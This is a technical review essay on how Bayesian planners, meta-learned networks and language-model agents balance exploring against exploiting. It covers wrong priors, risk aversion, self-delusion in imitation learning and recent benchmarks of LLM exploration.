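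Guez and colleagues explain the likely reason with an artificial version. Each task offers three new options, whose payoffs are equally likely to be 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, so the average is −0.8. The agent can also skip the task. If the tasks have almost nothing in common, what the agent learns in one is useless in the next, and it should skip them all. Posterior sampling draws an imagined payoff for each option, and at least one of the three is positive with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. It therefore keeps exploring at a loss, even though what it learns won't help in later tasks. In the simulations, BAMCP explored when tasks were similar and skipped more of them as they became less alike.

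BAMCP is still in use. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adapts it to continuous states and to goals written as logical formulas. In *VariBASed*, de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to learn both the belief and the plan, though they note that existing methods of this kind still take substantial resources to train. A separate question is whether a network with fixed weights can learn to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy without explicit search.

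### What a wrong prior does

A Bayes-optimal agent plans perfectly given its *prior*, the belief it starts with, but a wrong prior can still make it timid or reckless. Suppose the indexing tool works in a share q of all repositories. Over nine tasks, trying it first changes the expected total by 5q − 0.5. If q is 20% but the agent believes it is 5%, the agent never tries the tool and misses an average gain of 0.5 per repository. If q is 2% but the agent believes it is 20%, the agent always tries the tool and loses an average of 0.4 per repository.

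As with the earlier tool, only the agent that overrates this one discovers its mistake. That agent loses at most 0.5 in any repository, while the timid agent loses 4.5 wherever the tool would have worked. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) notes more generally that the effect of a wrong prior usually fades with more data in passive learning, but may persist when the agent chooses what to observe. A longer series helps the timid agent, since a 5% belief that the tool works is enough to justify trying it once 20 tasks remain, though a belief of exactly zero is never enough.

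Noise can prolong recklessness too. An agent might start out as confident in an unreliable tool as if it had already seen 18 successes and 2 failures. It would then need 16 real failures in a row before its estimate of the tool's success rate fell to one half.

Theorists have put limits on the damage. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider posterior sampling over H rounds with average rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and right priors give to any event. They prove that using the wrong prior changes the expected total by at most

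2H²ε,

and that in the worst case no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a belief of 5% instead of 20%, ε is 0.15, and the bound over nine tasks is 24, more than the agent could possibly earn. The actual loss is only 0.16, so the guarantee is very loose in this example.

A Bayes-optimal agent has a better guarantee, losing at most 2Hε. Any fixed policy's expected total differs by at most Hε between the two priors, so the agent can overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one by at most Hε each. For the tool, the bound is 2.7 and the actual loss is 0.5. This loss is larger than under posterior sampling because the planner has a sharp threshold and never tries the tool, while the sampler sometimes tries it by chance.

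Over a very long series, a prior that gives the truth even a small probability may be good enough, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that many real tasks end before the data can correct the prior. The size of that probability also matters. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies a special case in which the true model has prior probability p. When p is small, the worst-case regret of posterior sampling over T rounds grows as √(T/p), so dividing p by 100 can multiply regret by ten.

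Even a prior that is right on average can make a planner perform worse. Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on an infinite grid in which each cell's chance of holding a reward is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Row numbers average 2/3 and column numbers average 1/3. When they gave the planner a prior that swapped these averages, it still had the right overall chance of a reward, 2/9, but it made the wrong inferences from each cell it visited and collected fewer rewards than it did with the correct prior.

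### When the worst outcomes count more

A Bayes-optimal agent is also *risk-neutral*, meaning that it maximises the average total regardless of how widely the totals vary. A user may prefer a lower average if it means fewer terrible nights. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a common way to express this preference. At level α, it is the average over the worst share α of outcomes, so α = 0.2 covers the worst fifth and α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

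Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent definition with an imaginary adversary. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as all the probabilities still add up to 1. CVaR is the average that remains after it has done its worst. For the indexing tool, the adversary raises the probability of failure from 1 − q to (1 − q)/α, or to 1 if that is smaller. Applying the old threshold to the changed probabilities shows that the agent should try the tool only if

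q > 1 − αN/(N + 1).

At α = 1, this is the familiar 1/(N + 1). With nine tasks and α = 0.2, the agent needs to be more than 82% sure that the tool works, compared with 10% at α = 1.

More tasks hardly help, because the threshold never falls below 1 − α. Suppose the tool works with probability 0.8 and 1,000 tasks remain. Trying it gives an 80% chance of earning 1,000 instead of 500, and a 20% chance of earning 499.5. The worst fifth of outcomes are all failures, so an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.2 refuses. Its risk aversion stops it from probing at all, even though a single test would lose at most 0.5 and show whether the tool works.

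The result depends on what the designer counts as one outcome. With q = 0.5, α = 0.2 and nine tasks per repository, the agent never tries the tool if each repository counts as a separate outcome. But if the outcome is the combined total from ten independent repositories, trying the tool in each averages about 54 over the worst fifth of outcomes, compared with 45 for never trying it. A designer who measures risk one job at a time may forbid tests that would look safe over a month of work.

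Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game between the agent and an adversary. The adversary has a limited budget for making bad environments more likely or making bad luck more likely within any environment, so the policy guards against both uncertainty about the environment and chance within it. Their planner, RA-BAMCP, adds points to BAMCP's search tree where the adversary changes the probabilities, and searches for the adversary's most damaging changes. Working out which changes the budget allows requires the exact probabilities at every point, so the planner has to update the belief throughout the tree and can only use fairly simple priors.

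The test is a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 at a time over six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning, but its prior for that chance has a mean of 10/11. The table gives results over 2,000 games.

| Planner | Average final money | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
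| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |

At α = 0.2, the agent gives up about a fifth of its average winnings to improve its bad games slightly. At α = 0.03, it hardly bets, despite very favourable odds. The first bet loses with probability 1/11, or about 9%, so the worst 3% of games could all begin with a loss. The adversary can therefore make that loss certain, as it could with the indexing tool's failure.

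Risk aversion was more useful in their second test, in which a car crosses a network of roads and the speed of each type of road is unknown. BAMCP's score averaged 50.16 overall but only 5.56 in its worst 3% of trips. With α = 0.03, RA-BAMCP averaged 29.56 overall and 23.51 in its worst 3%. The car has to take some road, but a cautious planner can choose a more predictable route.

Other kinds of aversion also make agents more reluctant to probe, though the experimental evidence is mixed. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) penalises only uncertainty about the environment and concludes that this leads to less exploration. In its grid world, however, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the mildest of three penalties made the agent overly cautious but the two stronger ones did not, which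 suggests that the training was unreliable.

The theoretical case is clearer. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) studies a choice between a project with a known return and one whose results are obscured by noise of unknown distribution. In one small example, the known project returns 1 and the uncertain one returns either 2 or 0, plus noise whose average could be as low as −0.5. In the last period, an agent that plans for the worst noise chooses the uncertain project only if it is at least 75% sure of the higher return, instead of 50%. In the full model, Pourbabaee proves that the required confidence rises with the agent's aversion to this ambiguity. It rises further if an expert supplies clear information about the uncertain project, because the agent then has less need to learn by trying it. For the coding agent, a maintainer who can answer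 questions about the indexing tool would be such an expert.

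## Does a model with fixed weights compute this trade-off?

BAMCP simulates possible environments before every action. A network with fixed weights can behave like a Bayesian planner without doing this, because much of the planning can happen during training. The training objective largely determines which rule the network comes to resemble.

### Training on reward

*Memory-based meta-learning* trains a network on many short episodes, each in an environment drawn at random from a collection. The network does not know which environment it is in, and during an episode it can adapt only in context. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this favours Bayesian behaviour even though nothing in the training computes a belief. Among all the training episodes that contain a given history, each environment appears in proportion to its posterior probability,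 a fact that BAMCP's search tree also relies on. The network therefore has to act as a Bayesian planner would to earn the highest average reward after that history.

Suppose a designer trains a network in simulated repositories, 20% of which support the indexing tool, and scores it on its total reward over nine tasks. Training then favours trying the tool on the first task, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. The network learns the 20% rate from the training repositories, so it starts with a wrong prior if the rate in real repositories is different. If the designer instead scored each task separately, training would favour never trying the tool, because text search earns more reward on average in a single task.

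Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on problems with known solutions. Their networks were recurrent, so they carried a summary of the past from one step to the next. In four of the 14 problems, the network chose between two options with unknown payoffs at each of 20 steps, and was trained to maximise its discounted reward. The researchers compared it with an agent that always took the option with the higher Gittins index, which is optimal here. Both earned practically the same reward, and separate training runs all converged on this behaviour.

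Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' memory. If each option either succeeds or fails, an optimal agent needs to remember only how many times each has succeeded and failed. They trained a second network to translate these counts into the first network's memory state, and another to translate back. The translations fitted well, but this is weaker evidence than the rewards, because translations for untrained networks often fitted about as well.

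A problem with two options and 20 steps is very small. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, give two conditions for closely approximating Bayesian inference: the network must be able to represent the solution, and training must find it. They know of no theorem that guarantees training will find it. Ortega and colleagues add that the number of histories a network has to tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Training on average reward also produces a risk-neutral agent. Ortega and colleagues suggest that a designer could make the agent more cautious by changing the mix of training environments in response to the network's performance, much as Rigter and colleagues' adversary does during planning.

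### Training on recorded actions

A designer can train a network to predict good actions instead of training it on rewards. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT). Each training example contains a history from some environment, a current state and the best action in that state. The network learns to predict the action from the history and the state. The designer has to know the best action in each training environment to label the examples, but not how an uninformed agent should explore.

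Before the first task in the repository example, the best action is the tool in 20% of cases and text search in 80%, so the most accurate prediction gives the tool a probability of 20%. Drawing an action at random from this prediction is posterior sampling, and an agent that does this tries the tool one time in five. The agent needs the random draw because if it always took the most probable action, it would use text search on every task and never learn whether the tool works.

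Lee and colleagues trained their network, DPT, on problems with five options and histories of up to 500 steps. It explored about as well as standard hand-designed algorithms, although the researchers had never trained it to explore. They also proved that under certain conditions DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling.

*Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a transformer on records of a source algorithm learning many tasks from scratch. The transformer learns to predict each action from the part of the record before it. The context has to be long enough to show the source algorithm improving, or the transformer only copies a fixed level of skill. The transformer also copies how the source algorithm explores, so if that algorithm never tries unfamiliar tools, the transformer won't either.

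One of their tests had ten options and 100 trials. The source algorithm was optimistic, favouring options it had rarely tried. During training, rewards came mostly from the odd-numbered options. The distilled network did well on new problems of this kind and also coped when the researchers moved most of the rewards to the even-numbered options. An otherwise identical network trained only on experts' actions did poorly in both settings.

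An expert who already knows the task has no reason to probe. In the repository example, the expert uses the tool on every task if it works and text search on every task if it doesn't. For q = 0.2, a network that imitates records of this expert starts with the tool 20% of the time. If it starts with text search, it continues with text search, because the expert never switched. The table compares the average totals for the same q, assuming every agent returns to text search after a failed try.

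| What the network learned from | When it tries the tool | Nine tasks | 99 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on each task alone | Never | 4.50 | 49.50 |
| Records of informed experts | On the first task with probability 20%, otherwise never | 4.60 | 51.40 |
| Best actions for given histories | With probability 20% on each task until it has tried once | 4.71 | 58.60 |
| Total reward over the series | At once | 5.00 | 59.00 |

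*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) treats several of these supervised methods as a single method, differing in which algorithm's actions the network imitates. A language-model agent has usually been trained in a mixture of ways. Much of the text it learned from was written by people who already knew what they were doing, and its later reinforcement learning may have scored single tasks or long sequences of them. The theory therefore does not firmly predict how such an agent will explore.

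### Do trained networks really sample from a belief?

The proof linking DPT to posterior sampling assumes a sufficiently expressive network and unlimited training data. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) calls the link rigorously proved, and describes the network as implicitly forming a belief, drawing an environment from it and following the best policy for that environment. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions that every posterior sampler must meet and checked whether trained networks meet them.

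One condition is *sufficient-statistic invariance*. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that contains everything relevant to the belief. Two histories with the same summary must lead to the same action probabilities. For example, if a tool has a fixed success rate, two successes followed by a failure should have the same effect as a failure followed by two successes. If an option's rewards vary around a fixed average with normally distributed noise of known size, only the number of tries and the total reward matter, so rewards of 0.4 and 0.8 should have the same effect as 0.6 twice.

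The other condition is the *martingale property*. If a model imagines what it might do and see next, its action probabilities after these imagined events must average out to its present ones. Consider a posterior sampler that gives the indexing tool a probability of 20%. With probability 0.8 it uses text search next, learns nothing, and stays at 20%. With probability 0.2 it tries the tool, and then moves to 100% if the tool works and to zero if it fails. The average is

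0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.2.

If the average were 0.3, the model could predict which way its estimate would move, so the estimate should already have moved.

Chen and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of bandit problem, with rewards that were normally distributed, binary, or dependent on known features of the options. They tested invariance by sorting each history from lowest reward to highest and, where rewards were not binary, by replacing each option's rewards with different ones that had the same total. They compared action probabilities before and after each change in 5,000 environments and found a systematic difference in every test. Making the architecture ignore order removed the effect of sorting, but the networks still failed the test with replaced rewards.

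The original DPT predicts only actions, so for the martingale test Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learned to predict the best action together with its reward, and failed every test. It was poorly suited to this test, because even a perfect version should fail. In the repository example, it would generate a successful try of the tool 20% of the time and text search otherwise, but never a failed try. Its average probability of choosing the tool would then rise from 20% to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. The other variant, GDPT, learned to predict the next action and reward in records of posterior sampling, which include failures. This made the test fairer, but GDPT still failed in all but two settings.

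These failures may matter less for decisions than they seem to. In the problems with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's regret closely followed that of posterior sampling. The tests detect a difference but don't measure its size. For example, if an option's probability changed by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of two points, 5,000 comparisons would give a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷⁰. When two options have expected rewards of 0.70 and 0.69, even moving ten percentage points of probability to the worse one lowers the expected reward by only 0.001 per round.

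The altered histories were also unusual. A run of 500 rewards in rising order almost never occurs by chance, and the replacement rewards were more widely scattered than real ones. So the networks had not learned the general rule, but they may still come close to it on the kinds of history they saw in training. Not every violation is a mistake. A Bayes-optimal agent with nine tasks left tries the tool with probability 1, although it sees only a 20% chance that it will want the tool afterwards, so it fails the martingale test too. In a repository that other people keep changing, recent results should count for more than old ones, so the order of the history should matter.

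The violations are more worrying when learning depends on small probabilities. If an agent should try a new option 5% of the time but does so only 0.1% of the time, its average wait for the first try rises from 20 rounds to 1,000. A short comparison of regret could easily miss this delay. A designer who reads the network's probabilities as a measure of its confidence could also be misled, even if the network usually chooses well.

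Chen and colleagues took the idea for the martingale test from Falck, Wang and Holmes, who found similar violations in 2024 in the predictions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Those language models are now old, and Chen and colleagues' transformers had only four layers, so neither study settles how current models behave.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

The network that imitates experts has another problem besides a lack of examples to copy. The experts in its training records knew whether the tool worked, so when they chose text search, that was evidence that it didn't. When the network picks text search by chance, the choice reveals nothing about the tool, but the network makes its next prediction as if an expert had chosen. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*.

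One of their examples has five options. The best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert knows which is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and chooses each of the others 10% of the time. A network learns to predict the expert's records perfectly, then acts by sampling from its own predictions.

At first, the network gives each option a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it happens to choose option 3. If it interprets this as the expert's choice, Bayes' rule raises the probability that option 3 is best to

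(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

The network has not yet seen any result. If option 3 now pays nothing, the probability falls to

(0.6 × 0.25)/(0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 33%.

So after an uninformed guess and a failure, the network is more confident in option 3 than it was at the start. Choosing an option multiplies its odds relative to any other option by 6, and a failure divides them by only 3, so every failed try doubles them.

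To remove the error, the agent has to treat its own action as an *intervention*, meaning something it set without knowing the hidden fact. The choice of option 3 was equally likely whichever option was best, so it leaves the belief at 20%. Only the result counts as evidence. After the failure, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.25)/(0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 7.7%.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of each method, with option 1 the best in every run. One of the deluded agents chose option 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five rewards. Another settled mostly on option 2, and the third found option 1. The three agents that treated their actions as interventions tried more options early on, and all had moved to option 1 by the end.

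A designer can prevent the error during training by letting the network choose its own actions and then asking the expert what they would have done. The network learns to predict the expert's answer from a history that contains its own uninformed choices, so it learns that these choices are not evidence. Records of experts are not enough for this method, because they do not show what would have happened after a different action.

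DPT avoided the problem in Lee and colleagues' bandit experiments because the actions in its training histories did not depend on which option was best. Algorithm Distillation is also fairly safe, because the learner it imitates started with no information about the task, so its actions add no evidence beyond what is already in its record. But if the context omits the early part of that record, later actions may reflect information that is missing from the context, and the error could return.

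Language models learn from text by people who often knew more than they wrote down. An engineer who deletes a directory without recording a check of its contents has often checked them earlier. A coding agent that writes the same command might then continue as if somebody had checked that the directory was safe to delete. According to Ortega and colleagues, this error is small when observations are very informative about the task, and can be large when they are ambiguous. For example, the agent would quickly correct its mistake if a test failed immediately, but not if nobody needed the missing file until next month.

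### When the action does not follow the belief

An agent can also have the right information and still not act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, in a small grid world. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step, its prompt showed the whole grid and whether it held the key, so it didn't need to explore or remember anything.

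The researchers trained classifiers to predict the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activations. They treated the classifiers' output as the model's belief. They also estimated how highly the model valued each state from its choices. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best action under this belief minus the expected value of the action the model chose. If the best action is going up, with an expected value of 2.0, and the model goes left, with an expected value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

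When the researchers forced the model to act before reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. After the model had reasoned, the gap was 0.268, even though the classifiers had become less certain about where it was. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the model's use of information more than the information itself. But these figures depend on rough estimates of the model's values, which predicted its action in new states only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the change may come from the measurement.

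Asking the model direct questions gives simpler evidence. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then went that way. The researchers also tracked which action the model preferred as its reasoning progressed. Its preference changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its answers about the current state changed in only 14 of those cases. In 161 cases, the model switched from preferring a good action to preferring a bad one, and in 66 of these all six of its answers stayed correct. A designer who checks only whether an agent can describe its situation would miss these failures.

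The model's own text strongly influenced its choice. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. The assertion contained no new fact about the grid, so this resembles self-delusion, though the experiment does not show that the cause is the same.

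### Keeping the belief outside the model

A designer could keep an explicit belief in separate software, since a language model's implicit belief may be incoherent or fail to guide its actions. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue for this design in *Position*. Language models and tools supply evidence, and a controller maintains probabilities for a few facts that matter to the decision. The controller requests more evidence only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

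For the conversion script, the controller would start with a 60% belief that the script works. Suppose it asks a second model to review the code. Past records show that this reviewer approves 90% of working scripts and 40% of broken ones. After an approval, the belief becomes

(0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 77%.

Starting the full job is now worth 0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 20 ≈ 3.1. Trying ten records first is worth 0.77 × 10 − 1 ≈ 6.7, so the controller runs the trial. Anyone can inspect this calculation, change the penalty for a failure, and see how the decision changes.

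It is hard to know how strongly a language model's message should count as evidence. Suppose the controller asks the same reviewer four times and gets four approvals. If it treats them as independent, its explicit belief rises to 97%. Above 95%, starting the full job looks better than running the trial, so the controller skips the trial. But a reviewer that overlooked a bug once will probably overlook it again. If the last three answers only repeat the first, the belief should still be 77%, and skipping the trial lowers the expected value by about 3.6. In that case, the extra calls have made the controller overconfident and its decision worse.

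Papamarkou and colleagues recognise this problem. They recommend learning the reliability of each source from past outcomes and giving related messages less weight. Their update raises the probability of each message to a power α:

new belief ∝ old belief × P(message | fact)^α.

With α = ¼, four identical approvals count as one. But the controller needs enough past cases with known outcomes to choose α well, and cases involving a new tool or an unusual repository may not resemble them. Critics can fairly object that the design moves the hard problem from the language model into the model of its messages. Papamarkou and colleagues answer that the messages can at least be calibrated against measured outcomes, and that the controller can become more conservative or consult a person when its calibration gets worse.

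They present their examples as design patterns rather than tested systems, and concede that there is little evidence that ordinary prompting performs worse because it lacks explicit probabilities. They expect the advantage to grow in long tasks with high stakes and many tools. Even in such tasks, the controller can represent uncertainty only about facts that its designer included. If its only variable is whether the script works, it assigns no value to asking the maintainer about anything else, and it will convert records that the maintainer plans to delete next week.

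## Do language model agents probe too little?

Most language-model agents run without an explicit controller like the one Papamarkou and colleagues propose, so researchers have to judge from the agents' behavior how well they probe.

In early tests, language models explored poorly. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems as text. They tried many prompts, but only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only in one set-up. There, it reasoned before each choice, and a program outside the model replaced the raw history with a summary of how often GPT-4 had tried each option and its average reward. In the other set-ups, the models often dropped the best option early and never went back to it, which is incomplete learning.

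In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested models of the same period and found that prompt wording alone affected how much they explored. Models told to choose the option with the highest chance of success often settled early on a poor one. They explored more when told to *find out* which option that was. With the second prompt, GPT-4 kept up with standard algorithms when the success rates of two options differed by at least 0.4, but not when they differed by 0.2. When the models searched a 25-cell grid for a hidden reward, they kept returning to cells they had already visited, although they reached the reward easily when the prompt gave its location.

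All of these models are several generations old. More recent experiments use better models and are more informative about why an agent stops exploring.

### Searching past false leads

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) presents three search tasks in which a mediocre solution is easy to find and a much better one takes longer to find. The agent has a fixed number of queries.

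- In the hill task, the agent picks numbers between 0 and 10 and sees the value of a hidden function at each. The function has one narrow peak of height 20 and seven other hills, none higher than 5.
- In the tree task, the agent works outwards from the root of a tree with 772 nodes, and each query reveals the value of one node next to a node it already knows. Three of the six entrances lead to chains that start well and then hardly improve. The other three lead to chains that start lower but rise steadily to 45, the highest value in the tree.
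- In the clause task, the agent sets 15 switches on or off and sees how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition that needs four particular switches to be right at once. Changing one switch at a time usually reveals nothing about it.

The score is the best value the agent finds divided by the best possible value. A bad query uses up part of the budget but has no other penalty, so the agent has no reason to be cautious. The researchers compared the models with baselines that take only a few lines of code. In the hill task, for example, the baseline spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far.

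The table shows average scores for some of the models, all from 2025. The researchers set GPT-5 and the first version of GPT-5 mini to reason as little as possible.

| Model | Hill, 36 queries | Hill, 48 | Tree, 36 | Tree, 60 | Clause, 36 | Clause, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, more reasoning | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
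| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Simple baseline | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 scored 0.58 on the tree task, which is lower than the average score of an agent that never compares anything. This agent picks an entrance at random and follows one chain from it for as long as it can. Half the time it picks a good chain and reaches the maximum within 12 queries. Otherwise it finishes 36 queries at a value of 15 out of 45. Its average score is about 0.67.

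Comparing only the first node of each branch can be worse than not comparing branches at all. The first node has a value of 2 on the bad branches and 1 on the good ones, so an agent that checks all six first nodes and takes the highest always chooses a bad branch and ends up with a score of 0.31. The second node has a value of 3 on the bad branches and 5 on the good ones. Checking two nodes on each branch takes 12 queries, and following a good branch to its end takes ten more, which leaves 14 of the 36 queries unused. The agent can't know beforehand that two nodes are enough, but it can see how fast the values on each branch are rising.

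JafariRaviz and colleagues examined failed runs by an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the tree task, it tended to follow a branch to its last node, however little the values improved. In one run on the hill task, it spread its first six queries over the range and spent the other 42 near hills it had already found.

The baselines had some advantage because their designers knew the tasks. Spreading 80% of the queries is a good plan if the best peak is narrow, but it would waste queries on a function with one broad hill. However, the prompt did warn the models that the function might have many local peaks. Tests on 50 more versions of each task showed the same overall trends. General ability was a poor guide to performance, since the small Qwen3-4B nearly matched the baseline on the tree with 60 queries but did very badly on the other two tasks. GPT-5 mini scored lower in every column with more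 reasoning. The researchers did not test the full GPT-5 with more reasoning.

### When the names of the options mislead

Early results mislead the agent in these tasks, but an option's name can mislead it before it has seen any results. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, August 2026) tested this with three options that paid 75, 50 and 25. Each model made ten choices. In the main experiment, each option always paid the same amount, so one try was enough to learn its value, although the prompt described the rewards as random draws.

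In some runs the options had meaningless names, such as "f4tjo5". In others they had rank labels, such as "Highest Reward", which were either accurate or had the top and bottom labels swapped. The researchers scaled regret so that always choosing the best option gives 0 and always choosing the worst gives 1. Trying each option once and then staying with the best gives 0.15. The table shows average regret over ten runs when the prompt described the problem as a bandit.

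| Model | Accurate ranks | Meaningless names | Swapped ranks | Swapped ranks, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Qwen3-32B tried all three options in every run with meaningless names, so it clearly could explore. With swapped ranks, it tried an average of only 1.7, as an agent with a strong but wrong prior would. As with the indexing tool, the error lasts because the agent avoids the options that would expose it.

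Trusting the labels is reasonable in itself, since an option called "Highest Reward" usually does have the highest reward. On these figures, Qwen3-32B would earn more by trusting the labels than by exploring as it does under meaningless names if the labels were accurate in more than about 80% of problems. But checking the labels once would often increase its reward too. Suppose the agent has chosen "Highest Reward" once and has nine choices left. Trying "Lowest Reward" loses the difference between the two options once if the labels are right, and gains it nine times if they are swapped. The check is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a swap is above 10%, the same threshold as for the indexing tool with nine tasks left.

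OLMo also probed too little when a misleading prior couldn't explain it. In a version of the task about choosing fields to plant, the names were meaningless and favoured no option. OLMo still tried only 1.4 options on average and had a regret of 0.47, close to the 0.5 it would get by picking one option at random and never trying another.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the newest of the three, did much better with false ranks, but false priors could still mislead it. In another version, it recommended clothes from a prompt describing the weather and the customer's preferences. When the rewards contradicted common sense, so that a heavy parka might be the best choice in warm weather, its regret was 0.56.

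The last column of the table comes from a version with rewards of −25, −50 and −75. Subtracting 100 from every reward does not change which option is best or how much reward a mistake loses, but it made the models explore much more. In a separate test, Austin and colleagues fixed the first reward at values between −2 and 2. Qwen3-32B and OLMo were much more likely to switch to another option when that reward was below zero.

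Austin and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of rewards that models saw in training. The pattern is what one would expect from an agent that assumes an untried option pays about zero, since a reward of 25 would then look better than the alternatives and a reward of −75 would look worse. This assumption may be a second prior, about the scale of the rewards, that can hide or cancel the effect of the first. With only ten runs per condition, the small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones also appeared when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

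### Newer models and longer tasks

Neither study included any of the strongest models of late 2026. The limited evidence about more capable models comes from longer, less controlled tasks, and much of it is favourable.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to explore without giving them a task. Each model had up to 100 steps in each of three text environments: a simulated household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The researchers listed the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover, and measured the share each model found. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, found 89.5% on average. The older GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and three small open models found between 22% and 31%.

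Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks made the two small models that received it worse at exploring. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2% to 12.6%. This fits the theory that training a network only on immediate success does little to teach it to gather information. But the experiment measures how well a model explores when asked, and a model that can map a house on request may still not look around when it has another task to do.

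Some tests require the agent to explore. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of that model, gives its score as 99.9%. Whatever made GPT-5 follow the wrong branch of a tree does not prevent the newest models from learning a small, unfamiliar world by experiment.

The best evidence on probes that take a lot of computation comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which compared models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem under the same limits, and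 the researchers kept the best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by how much computation each needed to reach the same score. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between problems. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on this measure has doubled about every three months.

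Good probing is only part of the reason for this efficiency. A model that has read more research may start with a better idea and need fewer experiments. It may also predict results well enough to skip some of them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately on 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the last score would repeat and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Skipping an experiment with a predictable result is good dual control, but an observer who only counted experiments might mistake it for a failure to probe.

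Some of the older weaknesses also appear in TasteVal. The model o1, from 2024, typically made small adjustments to its first working solution. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution after the first 30 hours of processor time, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model. Even Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed to measure how much the result varied by chance. In the best human attempts, people measured this variation first and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 also put several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea halfway.

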